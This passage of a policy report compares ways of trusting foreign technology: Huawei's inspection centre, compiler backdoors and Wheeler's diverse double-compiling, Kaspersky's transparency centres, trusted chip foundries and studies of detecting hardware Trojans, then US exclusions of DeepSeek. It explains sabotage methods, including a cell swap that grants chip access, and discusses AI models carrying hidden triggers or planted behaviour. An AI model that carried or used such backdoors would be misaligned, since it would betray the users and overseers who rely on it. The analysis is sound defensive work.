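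Huawei's build process could not be relied on to produce the same output from the same source code. The computers that compiled its products still held source code and leftover files from earlier builds. Many of the build tools were long out of support. Some produced different output from the same input, and others optimized a program differently depending on the machine's settings. The NCSC had first demanded better control of this process in 2010. The inspectors described many of the problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected their findings at the time.

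In 2018 the board reported that Huawei and the inspectors had chosen four products for a trial and, after much effort, could build one of them repeatably. The board expected all the others to follow by mid-2020. A year later, no British phone company could install even the successful version, because it depended on other software that their networks did not have. The NCSC and the center decided that Huawei would do better to rebuild the whole process from scratch, and Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering.

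By the end of 2020, Huawei had delivered eight product builds that the inspectors could easily link to their source code, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. The files did not have to be identical, as long as someone could easily explain the differences. Reaching that point had taken ten years. A match does not show whether the code is good, as the Oversight Board had pointed out in 2019.

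### Tampering through the compiler

Suppose the files do match. The inspectors then know that this compiler turned this source code into this program, but not that it translated the code faithfully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed why this matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His attack works as follows:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. The source code of the password program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see the trick.
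2. The attacker therefore adds another change. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once, keeps the compiled compiler, and restores the original source code.

From then on, no source code contains the trick. Anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the tainted compiler gets another tainted compiler. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects users from code made by people they don't trust. A reproducible build doesn't help if everyone uses the same tainted compiler, because they all get the same tainted file.

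David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a way to detect the attack in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Let C be the suspect compiled compiler, *s* its source code, and T a compiler from an unrelated maker. Write X(*s*) for the program that results from compiling *s* with X. The check has three steps:

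1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler: C₁ = T(*s*). The bytes of C₁ will differ from those of C, because T translates in its own way, but C₁ should behave as *s* prescribes.
2. Compile the same source again with the result: C₂ = C₁(*s*).
3. Compare C₂ with C, byte by byte.

If C has not been tampered with and its maker produced it by compiling *s* with C itself, then C = C(*s*). C and C₁ both behave as *s* prescribes, so they must produce the same output when given *s*, and C₂ will be identical to C. If C contains Thompson's trick, C₂ will lack it because C₂ was made without C, so comparing the two will reveal the difference.

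Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and used it to detect a small Lisp compiler that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately corrupted in earlier work. The unrelated compiler only has to be free of the same trick. But the suspect compiler has to produce the same output every time, a condition some of Huawei's tools did not meet. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code.

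### From inspection to removal

Britain turned against Huawei because of American export rules, not because of anything the inspectors found in the code. In May 2020 the United States tightened those rules, limiting Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC feared that it and the center could no longer give sufficient assurance for some of Huawei's products, and advised phone companies to stop buying them. In July the government announced that Huawei equipment would have to be out of the 5G networks by 2027.

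American sanctions had also affected the center directly, because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary. To keep it running, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to transfer it in November 2020 to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

The 2021 report was mixed. Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the center reported during 2020. Huawei and the phone companies were also well on the way to replacing an obsolete operating system that ran on a very large number of circuit boards. But the board saw "no overall improvement" toward the software quality the NCSC expected. In ten years, the inspectors had been able to get individual flaws fixed but had not changed how Huawei wrote software.

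The board has published no annual report since. Culture secretary Nadine Dorries decided to shelve the next one, according to a Telegraph story summarized in City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The government later disbanded the board and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements," according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The company that holds the center was still active in December 2025, when it made a routine filing listed in CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*. The inspections may well be continuing, but the public no longer sees the findings.

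British policy has meanwhile moved further toward exclusion. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments the government proposed in August 2026. They would let ministers order companies in energy, health, transport and other sectors to stop buying from a supplier, without publicly naming the supplier or sending it a copy of the order. A supplier that doesn't know about an order can't respond by offering its source code.

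### Kaspersky opens its code

Kaspersky also responded to suspicion by letting outsiders inspect its code. In October 2017, a month after the US directive against it, the company announced its Global Transparency Initiative. In November 2018 it opened its first transparency center, in Zurich, where governments and business customers could read the software's source code, its updates and its rules for detecting malware. They could also have the program rebuilt from source to check that it matched the version on sale, which the inspectors in Banbury could not do at the time for any Huawei product in use. But visitors came to Zurich for a consultation and did not work on the code all year, as the Banbury staff did with Huawei's.

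Kaspersky also began moving data out of Russia. In November 2018 it started processing suspicious files from European customers in Swiss data centers, and it later did the same for customers in North America and elsewhere.

The Commerce Department still banned sales in 2024 because it had concerns that reading the code could not have resolved.

Reviewing Kaspersky's source code could not rule out misuse of its control over updates. A review covers only the version the reviewer has read, and antivirus software changes daily. A reviewer could in theory approve each update before release, but customers would then wait longer for protection against new viruses. And if Kaspersky chose to "selectively deny updates" to a customer, in the words of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, there would be no suspicious code to find.

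The bureau also objected that the supplier was still run from Russia. Storing files in Zurich makes them harder for the Russian authorities to seize, but it helps much less if staff in Russia can retrieve them over the network or if the company's leaders can later move them elsewhere.

Other companies build Kaspersky's software into their own products, sometimes under their own names. The bureau noted that the source code may be unknown in such cases. A customer who doesn't know that a product contains Kaspersky's code has no reason to ask for a review.

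Antivirus software was also hard to judge from its source code because sending files to its maker is one of its normal functions. A reviewer in Zurich would have found a function that copies suspicious files and sends them to Kaspersky. The company had never hidden that function, and customers wanted it. When Kaspersky collected National Security Agency files from a contractor's home computer, the software was, by the company's account, working as described. A reviewer can learn from source code that a program is able to send files, but not which files its operators will later request or who will read them.

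Kaspersky could fairly complain that no safeguard would have satisfied the bureau. An antivirus program without automatic updates or file uploads would have met some of the objections, but few people would want to buy it. A foreign government could apply the bureau's reasoning to an American security company. The transparency program seems to have addressed a different concern, since it could give customers some confidence that the software contained no hidden functions, while the bureau was worried about the visible ones.

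### What could a Banbury for AI models do?

Publishing a model's weights is closer to publishing a compiled program than to opening source code for review, as Kaspersky did in Zurich. Users receive a file of numbers that they can run, copy and alter, but they cannot tell what the numbers are for by reading them. In one respect they are worse off than users of a compiled program, whose maker has the readable source code, because nobody has a readable version of the weights, not even the developer.

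An AI model's closest equivalent to source code is its training program and training data. An inspector with both would know what went into the model and might find something damning, such as thousands of planted examples. But if they found nothing, they still could not work out from the data how the finished model would respond to a particular request, whereas someone reading source code can often work out what a program will do.

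Thompson's argument also applies to a model fine-tuned from someone else's, which can contain behavior that appears nowhere in the fine-tuning code or data, much as a program can contain a backdoor inserted by its compiler. Wheeler's remedy doesn't carry over. It relies on getting an identical file from two different compilers if neither has been tampered with, but training from a different starting model produces different weights even without tampering. Repeating the original training run exactly is another possibility, but it is also difficult.

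In one way, a downloaded model would be easier for an inspection center to check than a base station was for Banbury. Inspectors can confirm that the agency runs the same weights they tested by comparing hashes of the agency's file and their own. They would also have to check the program that runs the weights, but that is ordinary software, as are the apps and file formats around the model. Inspectors could read this code for the same kinds of mistakes that the Banbury staff looked for in Huawei's.

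The old problem returns with a hosted model, because the host could give inspectors one model and serve officials another. The agency would have no file of the served model to compare with the one inspected.

The center could run the model on isolated machines, with the settings and kinds of documents that a particular agency would use. The Banbury staff similarly evaluated whole networks as the phone companies had configured them, as well as single products. Inspectors with access to the weights could also record the model's internal calculations and search them with existing methods for signs of planted behavior, though no such search is conclusive.

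Questioning the developers might be just as useful. When the Oversight Board visited Huawei's Shanghai offices in June 2018, Huawei's engineers described how the company was supposed to manage outside software components. The NCSC's experts then picked one component, OpenSSL, and had the engineers search the live development database for it. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use far too many versions of it, some with known flaws. Inspectors of an AI model could similarly choose one set of training data and ask the developer to show, from its own records, where the data came from and who had changed it.

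The developer's records might still be incomplete or false, and the inspectors could not check them against the weights the way they can check source code against a compiled program. They also could not guarantee that the model has no trigger, because a model that behaves well in a million tests could still misbehave when given a phrase that nobody tried.

The center would also need the developer's cooperation. Huawei paid for the Banbury laboratory, sent its source code twice and opened its database in Shanghai because British phone companies were customers it wanted to keep. A developer that gives its weights away may have no contract with the agencies that use them, and would then have little reason to answer an inspector's questions.

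## How do governments get chips they can trust?

A computer chip is more like a set of model weights than a phone network or an antivirus program is. The buyer holds the whole product, but its behavior depends on millions of tiny parts that mean little individually, and changing two or three of them can do serious harm. The US military began paying for a supervised chip factory in 2004. Researchers have since measured how well an inspector with a microscope can check a chip from an unsupervised factory.

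### From design file to chip

Engineers usually assemble a modern chip from standard cells, ready-made circuits that each do one small logical job, rather than drawing every transistor. They choose the cells from a library of a few hundred types. The finished design file shows where every cell and connecting wire goes. Many companies that design chips own no advanced factory, so they send the file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the stencils for printing the chip's layers onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Other companies may then package and test the chips.

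A payments office can flag any payment signed by only one of two officials with a single XOR cell, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. An XNOR cell outputs 1 when its inputs are the same. If someone replaced the XOR with an XNOR, the chip would pass every payment signed by only one official and flag those signed by both or neither.

Engineers call a malicious change like this a hardware Trojan. A routine test would catch this one because the chip's output would be wrong in every case. A more patient attacker would change cells that affect the output only under rare conditions, which testers have no reason to try. An update can't remove a Trojan the way it can repair most software flaws, because it can't rewire the chip.

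The attacker doesn't need to own the foundry. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one employee with access to the files could make the swap, as could an outsider who intercepted the design file on its way to the factory.

### Supervising the factory

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called for a strategy to secure trustworthy chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. The next year the Defense Department set up the Trusted Foundry Program with the National Security Agency, and it later signed a ten-year contract with IBM, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The reasoning, according to IDA, a nonprofit research center that advises the US government, was that a supply chain closer to the customer gives the customer more control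 and leaves fewer opportunities for defects.

The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Defense Department agency, runs the program and accredits suppliers rather than individual chips. The official definition of trust, which Chesebrough (2024) reproduced in conference slides, rests on "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a component. Suppliers must maintain a chain of custody that accounts for each design and part at every step. A plant that handles classified designs also needs a government security clearance, for which officials examine who owns the company and vet the staff involved. Besides preventing tampering, the program aims to stop outsiders from taking a chip apart to learn what it does, according to another set of Chesebrough's slides.

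The Potomac Institute called the Trusted Foundry Program's name a misnomer because the program covers design, packaging and testing as well as the foundry. The program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists each company only for the stages it is accredited to perform. General Dynamics, for example, was accredited to design chips and act as a broker, while a plant in Essex Junction, Vermont, was accredited to make masks and wafers. The buyer needs an accredited company at every stage, because even a careful foundry will reproduce the tampering in a mask it receives.

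The program was meant for only some of the chips the military buys. A defense instruction, quoted in Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems trusted supplier accreditation* (2017), requires that chips in certain systems come from accredited suppliers if they are "custom-designed, custom-manufactured, or tailored for a specific DoD military end ..." The requirement doesn't extend to the ordinary commercial chips in the same equipment.

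### IBM sells its plants

The program depended on IBM, which had been the Defense Department's only source of leading-edge chip technology for more than a decade. Marie Mak, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the consequences to a House subcommittee in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015). In October 2014, IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. It completed the transfer in July 2015.

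GAO concluded that the military's continued access to the technology was uncertain, and it blamed the department as well as the sale. The Defense Science Board, which advises the department, had raised the need for alternatives as an urgent issue, but the department had not acted. At a U.S. House hearing, a member of Congress complained that the department had taken until 2009 to develop a strategy for secure access to chips, and then only because legislation required it. The government committee that reviews foreign takeovers had approved the sale.

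According to the Potomac Institute, the department had renewed IBM's contract in 2014 for up to ten years, but as a series of one-year options. The institute found no plan for losing the supplier. Accreditation lets a government examine a plant's owner but doesn't oblige the owner to keep the plant.

Building a government plant instead would have been extremely expensive. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explained in a 2024 study that the military orders many different chips in small numbers, and that neither it nor its contractors can maintain a state-of-the-art factory for such orders. Military demand once drove the whole industry, but leading chip companies no longer seek defense work, and some avoid it. The Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow* offers government customers of GlobalFoundries the option of putting several designs on the same wafer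 to save money.

The supervised plant's technology also fell behind. Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the government was working with a single factory, which could make chips only at 32 nanometers and above. The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser and usually faster chips. The military therefore often couldn't get an up-to-date chip made under supervision.

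GlobalFoundries stayed in the program. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* describes the third such ten-year agreement. In June 2023 the government accredited the company's plant in Malta, New York, which makes 12-nanometer chips, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). It accredited a plant owned by another company, onsemi, in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024). The complete loss of access that was most feared in 2015 did not happen, though the government had done little to prevent it.

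### Evidence about the part

The Defense Department responded to these problems by relying less on the factory and more on evidence about each chip, an approach it calls quantifiable assurance. If a buyer could show by measurement that nobody had tampered with a chip, the buyer could use any commercial plant, including the most advanced. Merritt reported in 2017 that the department hoped to use leading-edge technology from several factories by 2019.

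The change has been slower than that, and outsiders can follow only part of it. The Department of Defense's inspector general restricted access to the full text of its *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). In 2023 an independent panel of 27 experts reviewed the new approach at the direction of Congress. One of the three strategies it identified was still the trusted foundry, which Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) described as a layer of protection over GlobalFoundries' commercial production. In 2024 the National Academies found the two approaches running side by side, without a comprehensive plan to join them.

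In practice, where a chip is made has become one of several kinds of evidence that it can be trusted. Chesebrough expected accreditation to count as a recognized protection within the department's wider assurance framework. GlobalFoundries offers different levels of security for different military programs, from its own commercial protections to the government's highest accreditation. A buyer can pay for strict supervision where a Trojan would be most dangerous and accept less elsewhere.

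### Forty changes in 3.4 million cells

Quantifiable assurance needs a way to find tampering in a finished chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented at a security conference in 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the most direct method, which is to photograph the chip and compare it with the design file.

Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the files. They couldn't tamper with the finished chips, so Moos made ten changes at random positions in each file, and the others had to find the differences without knowing where to look. Some changes added a working cell where the other version had only filler, a cell that only occupies a gap. Others replaced one working cell with another.

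The inspection had four steps:

1. Mill and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip until the lowest layer, which contains the cells, is exposed.
2. Photograph that layer with a scanning electron microscope and join the thousands of images together.
3. Align the combined image with the design file and cut out a picture of each cell.
4. Look for working parts where the file lists filler, and compare every other cell with a picture of the type that the file names.

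The table gives the results, combining the added and replaced cells.

| Chip generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found, of 10 | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 | 136 | about 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 | 6 | about 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 | 15 | about 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 | 360 | about 36 |

Finding 37 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive, and the software needed only a few hours per chip. A person would have to check the false alarms, but a few hundred pictures is a manageable number. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometer chip, a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

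All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. The researchers hoped a cleaner room, a better microscope or machine learning would fix the problem.

The method also destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample from a delivery and has to install chips it has not inspected this way. It must assume that those chips came from the same masks as the sample and that nobody swapped them in transit. It therefore still needs some of the custody records that the trusted foundry program requires.

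### Cells that look alike

Moos had chosen his changes at random, which a real attacker would not do. Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out which swaps an expert would choose. They looked at vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples to work out where the vias belonged. They then compared every pair of types with the same width but different functions, giving a pair with identical via patterns a score of 1.

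Their method detected all forty of Moos's changes and produced fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, so better analysis solved the original puzzle. But the 28-nanometer library contained five pairs of cells that scored 1, and the 40- and 90-nanometer libraries each had one. The most similar pairs were often opposites, such as XOR and XNOR, the two cells in the payments example. Sharper images might distinguish some of these pairs, but the researchers concluded that the problem lay largely in the libraries.

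To see what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers examined the design of a small processor called Ibex, focusing on the circuit that decides whether a program may use protected parts of the machine. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, made the circuit always grant access, without any change to the wiring. Any program could then read passwords and encryption keys from protected memory. The researchers did not manufacture these chips or try electrical tests, which might reveal some swaps that a microscope cannot.

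Designers of sensitive chips can avoid using the lookalike cells, since the software can list the pairs in advance, and doing so has little effect on the chip's size or speed. They can also repair other weak points in a layout before sending it to the factory. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, defended layouts against three specialists acting as attackers.

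Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. A hostile foundry could also alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, which changes how a circuit behaves without leaving an obvious mark in the picture. They wrote that no practical defense exists against an attacker with unlimited control of the factory.

### The reference has to be clean

Both studies also assumed that the design file contained no backdoor. Puschner and colleagues stated at the outset that, under this assumption, the main dangers are in manufacturing and transport, and comparing the chip with the file addresses them. But if the file already contained a Trojan, the chip would match it perfectly, whether a dishonest engineer had added the Trojan, the design software had inserted it, or it had arrived in a block of circuitry bought from another company.

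Some other methods use a "golden chip," a chip known to be clean, instead of a file. *Golden Gates*, which proposes a faster mix of testing and imaging, lists reliance on a golden chip as a weakness of existing methods because the buyer might not have one. A chip from the same factory doesn't help if the factory tampered with every chip it made.

The military can often meet this requirement for custom chips, because its own contractors design them. It is harder to meet for a commercial chip, whose maker has no obligation to hand over the design file. Even if the maker did, the buyer would be trusting the company it wanted to check.

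### Section 5949

Congress has chosen to exclude some commercial chips. Starting December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the defense act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) names them as SMIC, which manufactures chips for other companies, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

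The FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed the details in February in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026). The rule was still pending in mid-August, according to TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese consulting company. Under the proposal, a company that wants to sell electronics to an agency must make a "reasonable inquiry" into where the chips came from and certify that none are banned. It may search manufacturers' websites or ask its suppliers. If the company later finds a banned chip, it must report it within 72 hours, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. Contractors must pass these duties on to subcontractors that supply electronics.

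For critical systems, the ban also covers products that use other products containing the chips. An agency could not buy a ground station for such a system if the station controlled a drone with a CXMT memory chip. But the proposal exempts most commercial services, so an accounting firm would not lose its contract over a chip in its office computers, whereas under Section 889 it could lose one over a Huawei router.

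Agencies may keep equipment they already have and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, until December 23, 2028, and agency heads can grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The FAR Council estimated the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years, nearly all of it falling on companies and others outside the government. Some companies objected that banned parts can enter a product at almost every stage of manufacture, which makes them hard to trace.

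Under this rule, the council asks who made a chip and doesn't require anyone to inspect it. The council argued that a threat in a chip becomes much harder to find once the chip is inside a finished product. A certificate can be wrong, but it costs far less than etching the back off every memory chip in a delivery of laptops.

Chips can also be excluded for reasons other than tampering. In the summer of 2026, with memory prices roughly four times their level the previous fall, Apple, Dell and HP were considering CXMT's chips. Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, opposed the idea in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (2026), even for Apple devices sold only in China. Akhter conceded that the case for buying was strongest if the only concern was a flaw in the memory itself. The objection, which inspecting the chips could not settle, was that large orders would help a state-backed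 company become a supplier the West could not do without.

By the end of August 2026, CXMT was suing the Pentagon over a different measure, its place on a list of Chinese military companies (Wang, 2026, *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*). The company argues that its chips follow a standard civilian specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. That may be a fair answer to the charge of making military products, but it does little to rule out tampering. A memory standard sets out how a chip must respond to the computer around it, so two chips with different circuits inside can meet the same standard.

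### Does a neural network have a design file?

Chip assurance worked best where the buyer had a controlled site and knew the chip's intended design. The buyer could then limit who handled the chips and identify incorrect cells by comparing them with the design.

A government could in principle supervise the training of a neural network by clearing the data center staff, guarding the machines and recording what goes into them. It might face the same difficulty as with IBM, because the companies that can train the best models are commercial and can change their plans or their owners. A government also can't supervise the training of a model that someone has already trained elsewhere.

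The second condition is harder to meet. A chip's design file exists before the chip does, and the factory's job is to copy it. For a model, no document written before training gives the correct value of even one weight. Developers do write down how they want a model to behave, but that description is more like the memory standard than the design file, because many different sets of weights could satisfy it.

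Later copies of a model can be checked against the finished weights without destroying either. But a match does not show that the original is safe. Moos could vouch for his chip designs because he had made them and knew what each cell was for. Even an honest developer could not vouch for a model's weights in the same way, because the developer does not know what each weight is for.

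## Which AI models have governments already excluded?

Most governments that have acted against AI models have named a single company, DeepSeek. The Chinese developer, backed by the hedge fund High Flyer, became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones. Anyone could use R1 through a free app or website, or download its weights. Within weeks, governments in Asia, Europe, Australia and the United States had restricted the app, the website or both. Few made clear what officials could do with the weights.

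### The Homeland Security order

The broadest American measure is Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek, which Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued under the 2018 supply-chain Act on the recommendation of the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but the department did not publish it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, until October 20. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also treats the October notice as the disclosure of an existing order. The law firm Morgan Lewis had predicted more orders in 2025, when the council's first public order was issued against Acronis.

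The order binds federal civilian agencies, except for their national security and compartmented intelligence systems, according to Bot Mutiny. The Act leaves orders for those systems to defense and intelligence officials.

Agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately. The ban also covers approved product lists, service providers' equipment lists, and online stores. Agencies also had to remove the products they already had, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." That phrase extends the order well beyond the app, but it is hard to apply to a model that another company has modified.

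Homeland Security required agencies that had DeepSeek products in July to remove them at once or seek an exception, whereas in 2017 it gave agencies 90 days before they had to start removing Kaspersky's software. An agency could apply for an exception in writing within 60 days, giving a "compelling justification," such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describing any other measures that would reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security, approves or rejects each request.

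The notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. If they ran from July 24, the deadline was September 22, four weeks before publication. This would matter little to an agency that received the order in July, but an agency that learned from a supplier in October that a product contained DeepSeek's model would already have missed the deadline. The interim precautions, such as monitoring traffic and logging data transfers, are only recommendations.

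### The evidence behind the order

Homeland Security's best-supported claim was about data. It wrote that DeepSeek collects personal information when someone creates an account and may also track users and "digitally fingerprint" them, which means recognizing a device by its combination of settings. The department cited DeepSeek's own privacy policy, in which the company acknowledged storing data in China. Like Kaspersky, DeepSeek did not dispute where the data went. The department was more tentative about the harm, writing only that prompts "may" carry sensitive data to China.

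The department relied on tests by the American mobile-security company NowSecure for evidence of weaknesses in the iPhone app. In February 2025 NowSecure reported that the app sent some data over the internet without encryption and used an outdated encryption method with a key written into the program, where an attacker could find it. Another laboratory can check these specific findings, but they describe the app as it stood 17 months before the order, and DeepSeek could fix such faults in an update.

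The department gave much less evidence for its statement that the models "may contain malware." Bot Mutiny lists three of the sources in the order's footnotes: the privacy policy, the NowSecure analysis and a report by a House select committee. Neither the privacy policy nor NowSecure's test of the app can reveal what is in the weights. The House committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers and copying American models. These are serious charges, but none is evidence that someone planted hidden behavior in the models to harm users.

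By then, the government had tested the models themselves. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). These findings are not evidence of malware.

Homeland Security thus had good evidence against the hosted service, dated evidence against the app, and little against the weights, but it banned all three on the same terms. An agency must use the exceptions process to argue that its own use is different, for instance because it runs the model on an isolated machine.

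### The defense and intelligence agencies

Congress had already dealt with most of the systems the order leaves out. The fiscal 2026 defense act, which became law in December 2025, contains two provisions on DeepSeek.

Section 1532 requires the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer off its systems and devices and to remove any already there. It also addresses AI from other companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Contractors may not use the banned AI to perform a defense contract. This restriction is narrower than Part B of Section 889, under which a company can lose federal work for using Huawei equipment anywhere in its business. A software company could apparently use DeepSeek for a commercial customer and still work for the Pentagon, as long as it kept the two jobs separate. The Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for purposes such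 as research, testing and mission-critical work.

Section 6604 bans the DeepSeek application, "or any successor application or service," from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to write standards for removing it, including from systems that contractors run. Agencies may still use DeepSeek for national security purposes and research if they take steps to limit the risk. Intelligence agencies need this exception because they can hardly study a Chinese model without running it.

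Congress seems to have borrowed the wording of Section 6604 from the 2022 law that removed TikTok from federal devices, which also named an application and its successors. That wording fits DeepSeek less well than TikTok, a service that one company runs, because an analyst can download DeepSeek's weights and run them with someone else's software. It is debatable whether that counts as using the DeepSeek "application".

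A Chinese developer can also fall under defense restrictions unrelated to its models. Alibaba makes Qwen, a widely used family of open-weight models. In July 2026, a Defense Department memorandum, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), required contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all purposes except one that was then before a court. Since June 30, 2026, the department has generally been unable to sign contracts with companies on its list of Chinese military companies. But people can download Qwen without signing a contract with Alibaba, so the listing alone does not determine whether a contractor may use the model.

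### Bills that would go further

The defense act for fiscal 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026. Two other proposals from 2025 show different ways to write a ban.

Senate bill 765 names only DeepSeek. It would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove the application and any successor from High Flyer or a company it owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The Homeland Security order has since achieved most of this for civilian agencies and covers more products. A statute would be harder to reverse, though, because a later secretary could withdraw the order.

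The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would replace the single name with a list. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would identify AI made by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and update the list, so Congress would not have to name each new company. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception, for example for research or counterterrorism. A developer could get its product removed by showing that no foreign adversary had produced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

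The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) thought federal restrictions could improve security and reduce reliance on AI from hostile countries, but doubted that the government could administer them. Staff cuts had left a "severe shortage" of people with AI expertise. The government needs them to identify risky systems and judge waiver requests, which could pile up. FDD also pointed out that the Trump administration had eased its limits on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China that same week, which could speed up DeepSeek's development. A purchasing ban may protect federal computers but does little to hold back a company whose customers are mostly elsewhere.

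### From a ban on foreign AI to a contract clause

GSA first tried to exclude models by nationality. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 would have banned all foreign AI components. Contractors could not have used models from Mistral, a French company, or DeepSeek, a Chinese one. The ban would also have applied to American products that contained a foreign model.

GSA published a new draft in June and took comments until August 3 (Edwards, 2026, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*). It issued the final version around the end of September as a "deviation," which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing rules before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

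The final clause addresses foreign control partly by making contractors pass a duty on to the companies that supply their AI. This works badly for open models, because a contractor can't bind a developer it has no contract with. Applying the duty to every open component would force contractors to give up most of them, but exempting them all would let a foreign developer avoid the rule by publishing its weights.

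GSA exempted only some open components from the flowdown, and its distinction between open-weight and fully open models helps explain why. A contractor using an open-weight model has no promise from the developer and no training data to examine instead. If the model is fully open, someone can at least search the training data for planted examples. That is a better reason for an exemption than the model being free to download. An exemption on that basis would not cover DeepSeek's R1, because DeepSeek has published the model's weights but not its training data.

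The clause and the Homeland Security order also apply separately, so a contractor that has met all of GSA's conditions on foreign control still can't supply a civilian agency with a product built on DeepSeek unless that agency has an exception.

### The app, the service or the weights?

US states moved sooner than the federal government, mostly by executive action. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Virginia's governor barred state employees from downloading or using "DeepSeek's AI" on state devices, and contractors from doing so on state equipment. No one may download or use it over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). A visitor who uses the app on a personal phone over a state office's Wi-Fi therefore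 breaks the rule. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models.

Virginia's stated reasons for banning DeepSeek include faults in both the app and the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists possible access by the Chinese government, unencrypted transmission of data, a failure to block harmful prompts, and vulnerability to jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Only the last two come with the model's weights and remain no matter who runs it.

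Other countries relied on different powers, and those powers largely determined what each of them restricted:

| Government | Who must comply | What it restricts | May officials run the weights locally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Homeland Security order | Civilian agencies | All DeepSeek products and products built on them | Only with an exception |
| US, Section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | The app and successor apps or services | Unclear |
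| Virginia | State executive agencies, contractors and network users | "DeepSeek's AI" on state devices and networks | Unclear, probably not |
| Australia | Federal government bodies | DeepSeek products, apps and web services | Unclear |
| Taiwan | Government agencies and other public bodies | The DeepSeek service | Unclear |
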